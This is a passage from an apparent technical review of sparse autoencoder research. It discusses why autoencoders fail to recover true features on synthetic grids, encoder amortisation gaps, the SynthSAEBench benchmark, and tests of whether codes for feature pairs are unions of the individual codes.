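Tang and colleagues describe one way training can get stuck. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, "red" and "triangle", which appear separately at strength 1, and two latents, of which at most one may fire. The first latent fires on either feature and outputs half of each, and the second never fires. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature. As long as the same latents fire, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the error. The unused latent receives no gradient, so training leaves it unused, although a solution with zero error exists.

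They call such a point a spurious partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every division of the features among latents that gives some latent more than one feature, provided an encoder can produce that division. The proof uses an approximate loss that is accurate only if inputs rarely contain more than one feature, so it does not cover the grid. The grid's autoencoders also had almost no reconstruction error, whereas those in the proof are stuck at a positive error.

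A more relevant result of theirs is that, with more latents than features, many different dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, and some contain none of the true features. For example, a dictionary in the grid's 64 dimensions could have 64 perpendicular latents and another 64 pointing in the opposite directions. For any input, one latent from each opposite pair fires and supplies the right amount of that direction, so the reconstruction is exact whatever the features are, and half of the latents are active. At λ = 0.01, between 45% and 48% of the grid's latents were active, which is at least consistent with such a code.

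The L1 penalty is supposed to exclude such dictionaries. Without nesting, the average L1 norm on the grid's data is 12 for the true features and about 28 for the opposite pairs, so the true features would have a much lower loss if the encoder could compute their activations.

That may be too hard for a ReLU encoder, which makes a single pass. Suppose each latent projects the input onto its own feature's direction and fires when the result is above 1. By a rough calculation for γ = 0, interference would make about eight latents fire for absent features, as many as there are features in the input. The encoder would also miss about a fifth of the features that are present. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier evidence that learning to compute sparse codes is difficult even when the dictionary is known, and that a good approximation needs a specialised recurrent network.

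The grid's own codes support this explanation. In 64 dimensions, no reconstruction needs more than 64 latents. A standard result from linear programming shows that any code with more can be replaced by one with at most 64 of the same latents, with an identical reconstruction and no larger L1 norm. Yet at every setting in the first table, the encoder activated at least 75 latents on average. (The count includes very small activations, down to 10⁻⁸.)

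The alternative is to solve for the code separately for each input. The FISTA algorithm starts with every activation at zero, compares the reconstruction with the input, adjusts the activations, sets small ones to zero, and repeats. If two latents could explain the same part of an input, this repetition means one of them can come to explain it alone. The accuracy lost by using a learned encoder instead is called the amortisation gap, as in the title of *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

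Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether the encoder caused the failure. When they gave FISTA the true dictionary, it recovered the features' strengths almost perfectly, even with 10,000 features. They then replaced the encoders of trained autoencoders with FISTA, keeping the decoder directions. This made no meaningful difference, because the directions were wrong.

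The encoder could still be part of the problem, because it trains together with the decoder. A decoder that has spent its whole training fitting poor codes may have learned poor directions, which a better encoder added afterward would not fix. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried a classical method that alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active at once, it scored about 0.98 out of 1 for recovery with 1,000 samples, and autoencoders did not catch up even with more data. At 5,000 features, the classical method also failed, and its directions had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

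These experiments also suggest that the grid's problem is solvable, but only by a small margin. Recovery improved sharply once the ratio of dimensions to features exceeded about 2ρ ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the share of features active in an input. The grid's ratio is 0.25, and the threshold is about 0.22 without nesting and 0.13 when every pair is nested. With 256 features, the grid is small enough that the classical method might work, and Plascencia lists a comparison with exact coding among the next steps.

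The grid does not contradict the proof by Peng and colleagues that a nearly optimal dictionary recovers the most common features. Their theorem requires codes with no more active latents than the largest number of features in an input, and the grid's codes have far more. More encouragingly, Peng and colleagues found that for two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match at all five larger widths, up to 131,072. Their theory predicts this agreement, but the agreement does not prove that the latents are the models' true parts.

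### Correlated features at scale

*SynthSAEBench* is larger and less crowded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built it from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per input. Some features appear in up to 40% of inputs and others in about 0.05%. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a child can appear only with its parent and only one child of each parent can appear at a time. Random correlations also link features across the whole dataset.

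The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, to imitate the shortage of latents expected with real models. None of the five types tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders did best when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored the latents as detectors of features, with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information needed to detect those features was available. Allowing more latents to fire made the autoencoders miss fewer appearances of a feature but raise more false alarms.

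As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlations between features from zero, most autoencoders reconstructed the data slightly better, but their F1 scores fell slightly. This is consistent with latents mixing correlated features, as in the small experiments on hedging. The average cosine similarity with the true features showed no clear trend, and changing the number of underlying correlation patterns from 1 to 100 had almost no effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the tree structure, itself an extreme form of correlation, and the overlap between directions masked the effects of the other correlations.

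These results don't contradict the toy results, but ordinary correlations may be a minor source of error when a dataset has many. The benchmark's scores also don't count conjunction latents separately, so a low F1 could come from a mixture, a combination or a feature that a narrow autoencoder left out.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which have a more capable encoder that chooses latents one at a time. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders reconstructed the data better, but their latents matched the features less well because the autoencoders had learned to exploit the overlaps between features. A better encoder might therefore help with the grid's dense codes without leading to the right dictionary.

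### Is the code for a pair the union of its members' codes?

All these scores compare latents with features one by one. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, instead look at which latents fire together. They give a trained autoencoder one feature, then another, then both, and record which latents are active each time. In a factored solution, the latents active for both features together should be the union of those active for each feature alone.

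Recall is the share of that union that still fires on the pair, and precision is the share of the pair's latents that belong to the union. The Jaccard similarity is the number of latents in both the union and the pair's set, divided by the number in either. In Till's solution, when both features are present, a third latent fires instead of the latents for "1 alone" and "2 alone", so all three scores would be zero for that pair.

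The main experiment used 10 to 100 nearly perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each present in 20% of inputs at strength 1. Bolik and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with 8 to 100 latents and an L1 penalty, and averaged the scores over every pair of features. Most scores were between 0.8 and 1. The lowest scores came from narrow autoencoders trained on ten features, where some latents that were expected to fire did not, but few fired unexpectedly. Bolik and colleagues suggest hedging as a possible cause.

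The average score can be high even when an autoencoder learns some combinations. *Broken Latents* used equally common features, and its eight-latent autoencoder learned a combination for one of six pairs. If that pair scored 0 and the other five scored 1, the average would be 0.83, within the range Bolik and colleagues observed.

Precision is also high for some dictionaries that contain no features. If a latent has no bias, its value on a pair before the ReLU is the sum of its values on the two features, so it can fire on the pair only if it fires on at least one of them, and precision is always 1. For perpendicular features and latents in random directions, recall and Jaccard similarity would both be about 0.67. A union score therefore has to be well above 0.67 to be much evidence about individual features. Low precision is more informative because it requires latents with a negative bias,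 like Till's combination latent.

In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions, the scores were poor for very narrow autoencoders and rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features. With 5,000 features, the scores became high before there was one latent per feature. Bolik and colleagues take this to suggest that the union property may not require a separate latent for every feature. But with 5,000 features at a rate of 20%, 1,000 are active at once, as many as there are dimensions. That is far beyond the limit at which Barin-Pacela and colleagues saw recovery, so these autoencoders probably had not found the individual features.

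The union property also failed in language models. Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents stopped firing. Latents for combinations such as "yellow shovel" could cause this, but so could a change in how the language model represents the noun. Matryoshka autoencoders, which should suffer less from absorption, showed a similar pattern, so absorption is probably not the main cause.

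### The missing experiment with more colours

None of these experiments settles what happens to "red triangle" when there are many colours and shapes. In the grid, the only features that depend on each other are a parent and its child, which never appears without it, whereas colour and shape are independent. Two ordinary features in the grid also occur together in only about 1 in 1,000 inputs, while with five colours and five shapes, each combination appears in 1 in 25. The lack of merged features in the grid is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder would keep colours and shapes apart.

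Anders and colleagues called for tests with larger groups in March 2024, but no research paper appears to report testing their design with more than two values per group, though someone may have tried it informally. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides synthetic features into groups of equal size, but each input takes several features from a single group. This is almost the reverse of coloured shapes, where each input takes one feature from every group.

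The trees in *SynthSAEBench* come closer. A parent with four mutually exclusive children resembles "colour" with four possible values, and a second tree could represent "shape". But the recommended autoencoder has only a quarter as many latents as there are features, so it cannot give every feature its own latent, let alone every combination. A direct test would need a dataset of only colours and shapes, and an autoencoder with enough latents to represent either all the parts or all the combinations.
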